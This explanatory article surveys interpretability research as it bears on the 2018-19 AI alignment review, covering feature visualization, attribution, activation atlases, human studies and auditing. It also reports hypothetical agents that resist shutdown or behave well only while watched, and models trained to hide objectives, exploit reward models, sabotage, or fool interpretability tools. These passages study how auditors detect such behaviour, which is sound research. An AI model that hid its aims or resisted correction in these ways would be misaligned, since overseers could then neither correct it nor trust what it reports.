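# Neural network interpretability in the AI alignment review of 2018-19

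## What did the 2018-19 alignment review say about interpretability, and why so little?

Interpretability, sometimes called transparency, is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, hope to use it to inspect a system before they trust it. In January 2020 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. The full version is about 8,300 words long, and its passage on interpretability is fewer than 200. Shah explained there why alignment researchers wanted interpretability tools, admitted that he had not kept up with the work, and pointed readers to one paper.

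### How an image classifier works

A neural network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It passes the list through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and, in the most common design, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation for that photograph. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the activations at one position in a layer form an activation vector. Image networks apply the same detector, called a channel, at every position in the picture, so that an edge or a patch of fur registers wherever it appears.

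The last layer produces one score, or logit, for each class. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a small classifier gives "cat" a logit of 5, "fox" 3 and "fire engine" 0. The powers are about 148, 20 and 1, so "cat" gets a probability of roughly 88%, "fox" 12% and "fire engine" under 1%. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the classifier used in the best-known interpretability work of 2018 and 2019, and it does the same with 1,000 classes of photographs from a collection called ImageNet.

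Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs labelled photographs through the network, and nudges each weight in whichever direction raises the score of the right label. The builders then have a complete record of every weight, and of every activation for any photograph they try, but the record explains very little. A weight of 0.4 between two neurons means nothing until one knows what those neurons respond to, and that depends on the weights in the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a post on Google's research blog, Carter (2019) likewise wrote that the way a network does its task can remain a bit of a mystery because automated training settles the essential details.

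### Alignment and corrigibility

A classifier that mistakes a fox for a cat usually does limited harm. Alignment researchers worry more about systems that pursue goals over many steps and may become more skilled than humans. Shah reports general agreement in the AI safety community that superhuman agents won't necessarily treat people well, just as people don't necessarily treat gorillas well. The argument concludes that we should have a good technical reason to expect these agents to treat us well, and that nobody currently has one.

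Several of the proposals Shah reviews aim for corrigibility. In the loose sense he adopts, an AI system is corrigible if it tries to keep people in control. It does not try to deceive them, asks when it is unsure, learns about their preferences and shuts down on request. This is a narrower idea than alignment. A system that works out exactly what humanity wants and seizes power to deliver it sooner is aligned in Shah's sense, because it is trying to do what people want, but it is not corrigible. Corrigibility is appealing partly because it seems to need neither great intelligence nor expertise in any particular domain. Some researchers reply that it is an unnatural way for a mind to work and that machine learning is unlikely to produce it, but Shah did not find that intuition persuasive.

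Corrigibility concerns what a system is trying to do, so it is hard to test from outside. Two assistants might both shut down promptly whenever a tester asks, one because it defers to people and the other because complying during tests keeps it in service. Their test records would be identical, and the difference would be in their weights and activations.

### What the review covers

Shah posted the review on 28 January 2020. It covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018, and links to more than 300 of the roughly 500 articles he considered. By default, he describes other people's arguments in terms they would accept and puts his own additions in italics. He does not name authors or organisations. His reasons for wanting interpretability are therefore best read as his wording of arguments then circulating among alignment researchers, and he may not have agreed with all of them. The arguments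 also reached non-specialists through *What's been happening in AI alignment*, a 2020 talk in which Shah assumed no technical knowledge of AI and drew much of his material from the review.

In the preamble, he explains why he covered interpretability so little. He lists it with uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy as relevant fields he had barely touched, mainly because he had not been following them. He also preferred articles that offer some conceptual insight to papers that mainly improve a score.

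Neither rule quite explains why the review covers interpretability so briefly. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, are on the same list of neglected fields, and Shah says he is no expert on them either. He still gives them several paragraphs and describes specific results, including those of a disputed paper whose main thesis he defends after reading six responses to it. He reports no results on interpretability.

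### Three uses for a view of the inside

The passage opens with a wish to "know everything the model knows". The phrase comes from research on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, for instance by splitting a hard question among an enormous tree of people who each answer a small part. Such supervision is safest if the tree has access to every fact the supervised system is using. For example, a medical model might recommend a dose without mentioning signs of kidney disease that its activations encode from the patient's record. A supervisor who sees only the answer may approve it, but being able to read the activations would give them a chance to catch the omission. Shah places interpretability directly after this line of research and calls the two very related.

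The next item is the search for situations in which a model stops being corrigible. (The published sentence reads "behaves corrigibly", evidently a slip, because it refers to the section on worst-case guarantees, which is about incorrigible behaviour.) Ordinary training lowers the average error over a set of examples, and ordinary testing estimates that average, so both can miss rare failures. If an agent defies its overseers on one input in a million, a tester who tries a million random inputs still has a 37% chance of never seeing a failure (0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37). If the failure occurs only in circumstances that no test reproduces, such as the agent's first real opportunity to disable its own off switch, more random testing will not help. An excellent average is good enough for most products, but even a single failure of corrigibility in a powerful agent might be unacceptable.

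Adversarial training addresses the problem by replacing random inputs with a deliberate search. An adversary, usually an AI system, looks for an input on which the agent behaves incorrigibly. The developers train the agent not to behave that way, and the search begins again. Shah describes a proposal to change this procedure by letting the adversary look for abstracted inputs, meaning descriptions of a situation instead of the complete situation, and by giving it interpretability tools to follow what the agent is "thinking".

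An invented example shows why both changes might be needed. Suppose an agent that runs a data centre would resist shutdown only after receiving genuine authorisation codes for every backup machine. The adversary cannot forge the codes, and the agent ignores fakes, so searching through complete inputs finds nothing. If the adversary could locate the internal feature by which the agent represents "these codes are genuine", it could test what the agent would do with that feature active, and find the fault without the codes. (In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents.) Shah adds that a mechanistic description of corrigibility, in terms of the computation itself, would make it even easier to verify that incorrigible behaviour is absent.

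Critics of the proposal argued that machine learning would not pick up the intended meaning of corrigibility, and that the trained system might be working against its overseers. Shah did not think this objection was fatal, because the adversary's purpose is to find the situations in which the concept breaks down. His answer assumes that the adversary can reach those situations and recognise bad behaviour in them. Elsewhere in the review he grants that the adversary should be more capable than the agent, and that one of about equal ability would probably give no worst-case guarantee, though it might be good enough. The plan therefore relies heavily on interpretability tools to make up for what the adversary lacks in ability. The proposal specified what the tools should do, but in 2019 nobody had tools that did it for an advanced agent.

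The last of the three wishes is to identify optimization processes inside a model and understand how they arise. Training is a search for weights that score well, and on a complicated task the best-scoring network may be one that runs its own search, with its own aim. Researchers call this mesa-optimization. Say a developer trains an agent on mazes in which the exit is always a green door. The agent might learn to plan routes to exits or to green doors, and it would score perfectly in training either way. But in a maze with a green cupboard and a red exit, an agent that had learned to look for green doors would competently plan a route to the cupboard. Shah gives a more worrying example, in which an agent that has learned to seek influence would behave well for as long as people could switch it off.

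Finding such a process requires knowing what to look for, but the review records that researchers had no agreed definition of an optimizer, a problem that better tools for inspecting networks would not solve. If anything that increases some quantity counts, then a bottle cap is an optimizer of the amount of water kept in the bottle. A better definition would have to refer to the mechanism, which is a reason to look inside networks, but in 2019 anyone who looked would have had no description of what they were trying to find.

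The rest of the passage briefly mentions that deceptive models might learn to fool the tools, and that interpretability has uses other than catching faults. The short version of the review also gives a simpler reason for interpretability, which is that it generally seems better to understand what one is building.

### Shah's view of the field in 2019

At the end of the passage, Shah admits that he had not kept up with interpretability research and could not say how it had progressed. He suggests starting with a paper on activation atlases, which are maps of what an image network has learned. Because he had not followed the field, the brevity of the passage is poor evidence that interpretability had not progressed.

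Shah had offered a judgement nine months earlier, in April 2019, as the guest on *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said there was a great deal of technical research on interpretability, but not much of it from an alignment perspective. He mentioned saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output; feature visualization, which generates images that excite a chosen neuron; and networks that produce explanations after the fact. None of them seemed "especially good" to him, though some gave more insight than people had had before. When the host suggested that the interpretability of neural networks was basically nowhere, Shah said that was basically right. He also warned briefly against fixing a system repeatedly until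 the tools find nothing wrong. The episode's reading list includes *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article on combining such methods, so he knew of the better work.

His hopes for alignment did not depend on those techniques. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the people then focused on the long-term future did nothing more. He called the figure extremely rough. On the podcast, he had said his optimism came more from the strategic picture, including the prospect of persuading people to take the problem seriously, than from any particular piece of technical research.

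Other documents support one half of his description, that alignment researchers wanted interpretability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, lists it as one of five ways to increase trust in an agent, along with design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. A map of safety topics from the Future of Life Institute has entries under monitoring for the transparency of "whiteboxes" and the interpretability of "blackboxes". *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers interpretability, robustness and reward learning, which analysts chose after consulting three summaries of recent progress in AI safety. Interpretability was an established part of the alignment agenda, and its near absence from the 2020 review reflects one person's reading habits.

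The other half, that little of the technical work took an alignment perspective, is harder to check. Shah was giving an impression and offered no count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found no existing dataset of conference papers that would settle such questions, and built one from 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards. It classifies the work much as Shah did, with interpretability as a subdomain of AI safety and explainable AI in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability. But a language model sorts the papers from titles and abstracts alone, so the result depends heavily on how authors describe their purpose, and two papers with the same method could be classified differently.

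The paper that Shah recommended shows how far interpretability tools were from what alignment researchers wanted. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in the online journal Distill under the same title as Carter's post, maps InceptionV1 and finds representations of electronics, buildings, food, animal ears, plants and watery backgrounds. These are real discoveries, since none of them can be read directly from the network's weights. But InceptionV1 only labels photographs, so it has no overseer to deceive or shutdown to resist. The method has not yet been shown to find an aim in a system that has one.

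## How did the methods of 2018 and 2019 show what an image classifier had learned?

Activation atlases use an older technique, feature visualization, which produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or combination of neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) brought together the tricks that make it work and published images for every channel of InceptionV1. The two Distill articles of 2018 and 2019 build on their version.

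### Drawing what excites a neuron

Unlike training, feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. A program starts with random noise, calculates how to change each pixel slightly to raise a chosen neuron's activation, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 rounds per image.

Repeatedly adjusting an image to excite a neuron, without further constraints, fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs. Most of the skill is in preventing these patterns. One method shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts before each round, so that only patterns that survive the movement build up. A stronger method uses a second network, trained to generate realistic images, to produce the image. The results look much better, but it is then unclear which details come from the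 classifier and which from the generator.

Collecting the photographs that most activate a neuron is simpler than optimizing an image to activate it. The argument against using photographs in 2017 was that they mix what causes the neuron to respond with things that merely accompany the cause. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, nearly all its top photographs will contain whole dogs' faces, whereas an optimized image needs only the eyes. Later experiments tested this argument directly.

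Optimized images can also mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a neuron. For one neuron in a middle layer, the first image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed that it responded to fur, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

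The same procedure revealed a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network, and said they had "almost no clue" how to select better ones.

### Following a Labrador through the layers

Even a perfect picture of what activates a neuron doesn't show whether that neuron mattered to a particular decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) tried to address this by combining feature visualization with other techniques. One of its examples is a photograph of a Labrador retriever.

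InceptionV1 runs every channel at every position, so the activations in one hidden layer form a three-dimensional block, which the article calls a cube. Two axes give the position in the photograph and the third gives the channel. A column through the cube at one position is the activation vector there. A slice for one channel maps where that channel responded, and a single cell is one neuron's activation.

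The cube alone is hard to interpret because it only pairs channel numbers with activations, such as "channel 112: 9.3". A semantic dictionary replaces each channel's number with its feature visualization and sorts the list by activation. For a position over the Labrador's ear, the reader sees a row of pictures with something like a floppy ear near the front. The authors preferred pictures to labels because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them.

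The dictionary shows that the network detected floppy ears. Attribution estimates how much that detection contributed to the "Labrador retriever" logit. For an activation vector h, the article estimates the contribution as h · ∇logit, where the gradient ∇logit lists how fast the logit would rise as each activation increased. Each neuron's estimated contribution is therefore its activation multiplied by its entry in the gradient.

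Suppose three neurons detect floppy ears, snouts and grass, with activations h = (2, 0, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, 1, −0.2). Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 1.0, 0 and −0.2. The ears support the label, and the grass counts slightly against it. A snout would have counted heavily, but its detector contributes nothing because no snout is visible at this position.

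Spatial attribution adds up the contributions of all channels at one position. It can show that the area around the ear mattered, but not which detectors were responsible. To find out whether a particular detector mattered, such as the floppy-ear channel, a user can add up that channel's contributions over all positions. This is called channel attribution, and it doesn't show where in the image the channel mattered. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so a user can also trace which earlier channels contributed to the floppy-ear detector.

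The method's weakness is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the logit equals min(h, 1), where h is a neuron's activation, so raising h above 1 has no effect. At h = 2, a slight change in h leaves the logit at 1, so the gradient is 0. The attribution is therefore also 0, even though removing the neuron would lower the logit from 1 to 0.

If attribution instead measures the effect of removing neurons, the credit each neuron gets can depend on the order of removal. Suppose the logit is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 1. Removing the first neuron changes nothing, and then removing the second lowers the logit by 1, so the second gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the first. Such attribution is called path-dependent.

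Olah and colleagues acknowledged that recent work had found many attribution techniques unreliable, but replied that path-dependence is not a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. This is a good answer for adjacent layers. In a linear function, activation times gradient is exactly the amount lost when the neuron is removed, and the min(h, 1) example needs at least one further neuron in between to cap the evidence. For layers further apart, they reported only that, in their experience, attribution from high-level features was much more consistent than attribution from pixels. Their opening example relies on this weaker reply, because it compares two possible labels using channels in mixed4d, a middle layer several steps from the output.

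There was also too much to look at, since a layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. The article uses non-negative matrix factorization to reduce these to a few groups. This technique lays the cube out as a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and uses the groups to approximate the table. Each group is a fixed mixture of channels with a strength at every position, and neither the amounts in the mixture nor the strengths can be negative.

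For example, three channels might respond to floppy ears, brown fur and grass, with activations of (4, 2, 0) at the left ear, (2, 1, 0) at the right ear and (0, 0, 3) on the lawn. Two groups reproduce these activations exactly. One is the mixture (2, 1, 0), with strength 2 at the left ear and 1 at the right, and the other is (0, 0, 3), with strength 1 on the lawn. A person can then look at "furry ear" and "grass", each with its location, instead of nine activations. Real photographs don't divide so neatly, and the approximation always loses some information.

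These groups describe a single photograph, and each new photograph needs its own set. The method helps a person follow how InceptionV1 processed this photograph of a Labrador, but it gives no overview of what the network has learned.

### Mapping a million activation vectors

The activation atlas was meant to give that overview. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges. In some layers, each vector has around 512 numbers. An algorithm called UMAP then placed the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones near each other. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average.

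They changed the usual objective for these images. Let v be the average vector to be visualized and h the activation vector that the developing image produces. The standard method maximizes the dot product h · v, which can be large even if h also contains a lot of activity unrelated to v. The atlas instead maximizes

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it penalizes images whose activations point in the wrong direction. With n = 1 and v = (1, 0), the vector h = (3, 0) scores 9/3 = 3. The vector h = (3, 4) has the same dot product with v, which is 3, but its length is 5 and it scores only 9/5 = 1.8.

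Each cell is also labeled with the class that its vectors most support, calculated with the attribution formula from *Building Blocks* and averaged over the cell. The formula is well justified in the last layer before the logits, where the relation between the vectors and the logits is linear. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture means little without its context.

The maps show how concepts develop from layer to layer. In a middle layer, sand and water occupy separate regions, and both support the label "sandbar". In a later layer, a single region combines them. Windows, cranes and water in the middle layers support the label "fireboat". Windows alone support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and water helps the classifier tell the two apart.

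### The baseball and the grey whale

Some regions of the map suggested mistakes by the network. When Carter and colleagues compared the activations supporting "snorkel" with those supporting "scuba diver", they found a round, shiny, metallic shape on the scuba side that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. The researchers called such detectors "multi-use" features. Unlike the neuron for cats and cars, a multi-use feature responds to very different objects that look alike.

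When researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

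The researchers then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and the most effective size. Because a patch might work just by covering part of the object, such as the whale, they compared each one with a patch of random noise, but they do not state in the text how often the noise succeeded.

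This is the best evidence in either article that the pictures correspond to something the network uses. People looked at a map, formed a hypothesis about a mistake, and changed the network's output by acting on it. Carter and colleagues say that attacks designed by computer are far more reliable, but those attacks don't show that a person has understood anything. But the ten patches are not a random sample of what an atlas suggests. The researchers note that not every comparison between classes reveals a usable patch, that some of the pictures had no effect, and that they had tested only one network.

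The paper lists further limits of the atlas itself. The atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so a detector for something absent from them will not appear. Averaging over too coarse a grid can hide important features, and a different projection or different settings can produce a different map. The atlas also does not show how a network builds activation vectors out of smaller parts, so it gives little help in thinking about new combinations. Readers cannot match a region in one layer with a region in the next, or usefully compare the atlases of two slightly different networks.

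The sampling limit is especially serious for alignment, because an atlas made from ordinary situations would not show how a system represents the rare situations in which it might fail.

### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

Neither article tested whether its pictures helped anyone other than its authors. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test on hidden layers, using InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

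The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time when they had feature visualizations as references and 92% of the time when they had ordinary photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 people repeated the result and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones. Feature visualizations were therefore informative, but less so than ordinary photographs, which require no optimization.

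Defenders of feature visualization could object that this test favours photographs. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, a person who wrongly thinks it responds to dogs' faces will still choose the right photograph. Optimized images, unlike photographs, were supposed to show which of the two the neuron responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more, which should be easier for someone who knows that the eyes matter and the rest of the face doesn't. Accuracy was about 68% with feature visualizations, 66–67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference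 images. The feature visualizations therefore had no measurable advantage over the other reference images, although this task should have suited them best. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended these results beyond InceptionV1 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which collected more than 130,000 responses on nine networks. Photographs helped people more than visualizations wherever the study compared the two, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. For two networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by choosing test photographs near the top of a unit's range instead of at its extreme. Accuracy with feature visualizations then fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped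 sharply, because people had learned what activates a unit most but not much about how it usually behaves.

Even the higher scores in these studies should be discounted somewhat. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the 2023 task on two networks but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the unit's response range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, the score expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other. They could still use the weakly exciting references to work out what the unit did not respond to, and choose by elimination.

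This shortcut probably doesn't explain why photographs did better than visualizations. Borowski and colleagues had also tested people who saw only strongly exciting images and so couldn't answer by elimination, and photographs still did better. With a single reference image, people scored 73% with photographs and about 65% with visualizations.

Colin and colleagues gave people a feature visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps together, and asked them either to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph or to describe it. Of the six networks tested, participants were most confident about the features of one called DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate for that network. This suggests that people's confidence that they understand a feature is weak evidence that they do.

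Newer visualization methods produce more recognisable pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, adjust an image until its activations are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximizing one activation. They made images from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and had a separate model name the class shown. It was right for 67% of their images, 7% of those made with the 2017 approach and 69% of real photographs. Their images also scored better than those of rival methods in a study with 58 people. But the method uses photographs of the class, so it loses some of the independence from photographs that was the original reason for optimizing an image. The main comparisons are with other visualizations, so it is unclear whether the new pictures would do better than plain photographs.

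### Do the pictures reflect how a network handles photographs?

A feature visualization could be easy to recognise and still activate a neuron through a path in the network that photographs don't use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in an ordinary InceptionV1 by feeding feature visualizations for the output classes back through the network and comparing the activations in each layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

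In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored around 0, meaning that a picture made for "cat" produced activations no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat need not have the texture of a photograph. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should activate some of the same detectors in them as a photograph of a cat does. The check covered only visualizations of output classes, so it doesn't show how poorly visualizations of hidden neurons would score.

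The same paper argues mathematically that a feature visualization, which approximates the input that activates a neuron most, reveals very little about the neuron's response to other inputs. Two neurons could share the images that activate them most and least, and so have identical visualizations, even if on nearly every other photograph one is close to its maximum activation and the other close to its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong further assumptions about the network, no way of reading such images can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint. Visualizations can still be informative in practice, as the 82% in the first experiment shows. The paper also demonstrates that someone who can modify a network can change its visualizations almost at will while barely affecting its accuracy.

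Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining it with other methods. The baseball experiment took this approach four years earlier. The atlas suggested that the network used one detector for both stitching and teeth, and the evidence for this came from changing the photographs.

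## Why would seeing inside a model help to align it, and have the arguments held up?

Almost three months before the review came out, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a much fuller case for interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes four ways interpretability might help, in Olah's order of importance. Olah, the lead author of *Building Blocks*, ran an interpretability team called Clarity at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments, though he credited many of the ideas to colleagues. Shah's review links to the post. Apart from catching faults, the uses of interpretability that the review mentions closely resemble the last three on Hubinger's list.

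### Auditing a model before release

Olah mainly hoped that interpretability would let developers inspect what a system had learned before releasing it, so that if they found a dangerous aim they could discard the system and train another. Even imperfect tools would help. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 50 are sound, 40 have a flaw the tools can see and 10 have a flaw they can't. A developer who picks at random gets a flawed system half the time, but picking from the 60 that pass inspection reduces that to one time in six. Hubinger adds that this works only if the system is not actively deceiving the tools.

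Someone found the confusion between baseballs and sharks by happening to compare the right two classes. Olah's team wanted tools that would find such problems without relying on luck, and measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any photograph containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Such a network would still do well on ordinary photographs of dogs alone or cats alone, so standard tests could easily miss the problem. The game can be scored because somebody knows the right answer. Hubinger's post reports no scores, and the researcher Daniel Filan, reviewing it about a year later, asked how often the auditors had won.

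*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a hidden objective to a language model, a network that generates text. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Anthropic's researchers trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then taught it to exploit these faults and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams examined the model without being told what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

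It is hard to say how much of this success came from interpretability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams had used it productively. But the teams that could look inside the model could also search its training data, which included the documents describing the faults. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic had trained it on those same documents, an advantage that an auditor of a real model might not have.

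Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, and examined it with a general-purpose sparse autoencoder. Several methods of getting the model to reveal its aim in conversation failed. But one of the 20 most active features they examined switched on when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which exploited supposed faults in reward models. The feature was a clue because it linked habits that look unrelated from the outside. It also responds to chemistry and other technical text, though, and the researchers, who already knew what they were looking for, weren't sure that a team without that knowledge would have learned anything from it.

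People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, avoids this problem by giving the game to an AI agent that can converse with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability and the data search were key to its success. However, the researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so its success rate may not hold for other games.

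A broader comparison was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. The behaviours included flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each audit it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

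With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% by having another language model write a wide variety of prompts, without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier models, with one exception. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent never succeeded by conversation but succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

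These results give some support to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique which argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. But the averages may understate what the tools can do. Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent, and found that the tools often produced good evidence that the agent then ignored, misread or failed to follow up. A more skilled auditor might get more out of the same tools.

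Anthropic now audits models as part of preparing a release. Its auditing agents helped assess Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but the findings in the published assessment came from an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations, not from interpretability. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the company's audit. A researcher reading transcripts from such an agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. The interpretability techniques that have been useful on production models have sometimes been very simple. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, where steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) worked better than more complex methods. Nanda leads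 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and this example was one of his reasons for moving the team away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

### Designing models by understanding them

Olah's next hope was that researchers would stop building networks by trial and error. He compared the field to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood. They may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they have watched an engineer calculate the loads, they will notice when nobody has done so. If it became normal to understand networks partly, the parts that nobody understood would start to alarm researchers.

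Understanding a network could also make experiments more informative. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah pointed out that researchers learn little from most experiments beyond whether the network's error went up or down. Looking inside can suggest what to change. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so someone who wanted a network with a better grasp of curved surfaces might add neurons there. But Olah added that while his team was working this out, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got "much better results".

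One worry is that if understanding networks helps people build better ones, interpretability will speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Hubinger reports that Olah answered by considering two cases. If design based on understanding beats automated search, AI advances faster, but the field also moves to methods that make alignment easier. If it doesn't, interpretability causes no speed-up and is still useful for auditing. Olah expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. He also thought trial and error was so far ahead of design based on understanding that interpretability would help with safety well before it sped up AI progress.

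One commenter, Raemon, said the first case could go badly if researchers learned enough to build a very capable system but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger answered that evolution produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so opaque methods can probably produce it too, and it would be better to have a safer route available. Shah sided with Olah, arguing that the direct effect of understanding a system is to make people more likely to build what they intended, and that the harmful scenario needs extra assumptions about the current state of the field. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't rule the scenario out. Olah's two cases show that the benefit would come with the harm, but not which would be larger or happen first.

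Neither the hope nor the fear had come true on any large scale by 2025. In 2019, the best example Olah could offer of interpretability improving a model was a fix for checkerboard patterns in generated images. In April 2025, Amodei still described AI systems as grown more than built, and wrote that nobody knows precisely why a system chooses one word over another. AI had become far more capable since 2019, mostly without that knowledge. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so the feared acceleration could still happen.

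### Feedback on how a model decides

Developers can train a model on people's judgements of its answers, but some faults are hard to see in any single answer. Suppose a model screens job applications and slightly marks down people from one neighbourhood. Each rejection looks defensible, so a reviewer has no reason to object. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed letting people judge the decision process as well, through interfaces like those for the Labrador. Hubinger compares this to asking students to show their work. The reviewer would see that the neighbourhood had counted against the applicant, and the training program would adjust the weights to reduce its influence. This is technically possible because nearly all the article's techniques are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter what the interface shows.

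The main objection, which the article itself raises in parentheses, is that a model trained to look right in the interface may learn to fool the people using it. In the example, the model might stop using the feature that the reviewer recognises as "neighbourhood" and instead rely on a mixture of surname, school and bus route that has the same effect.

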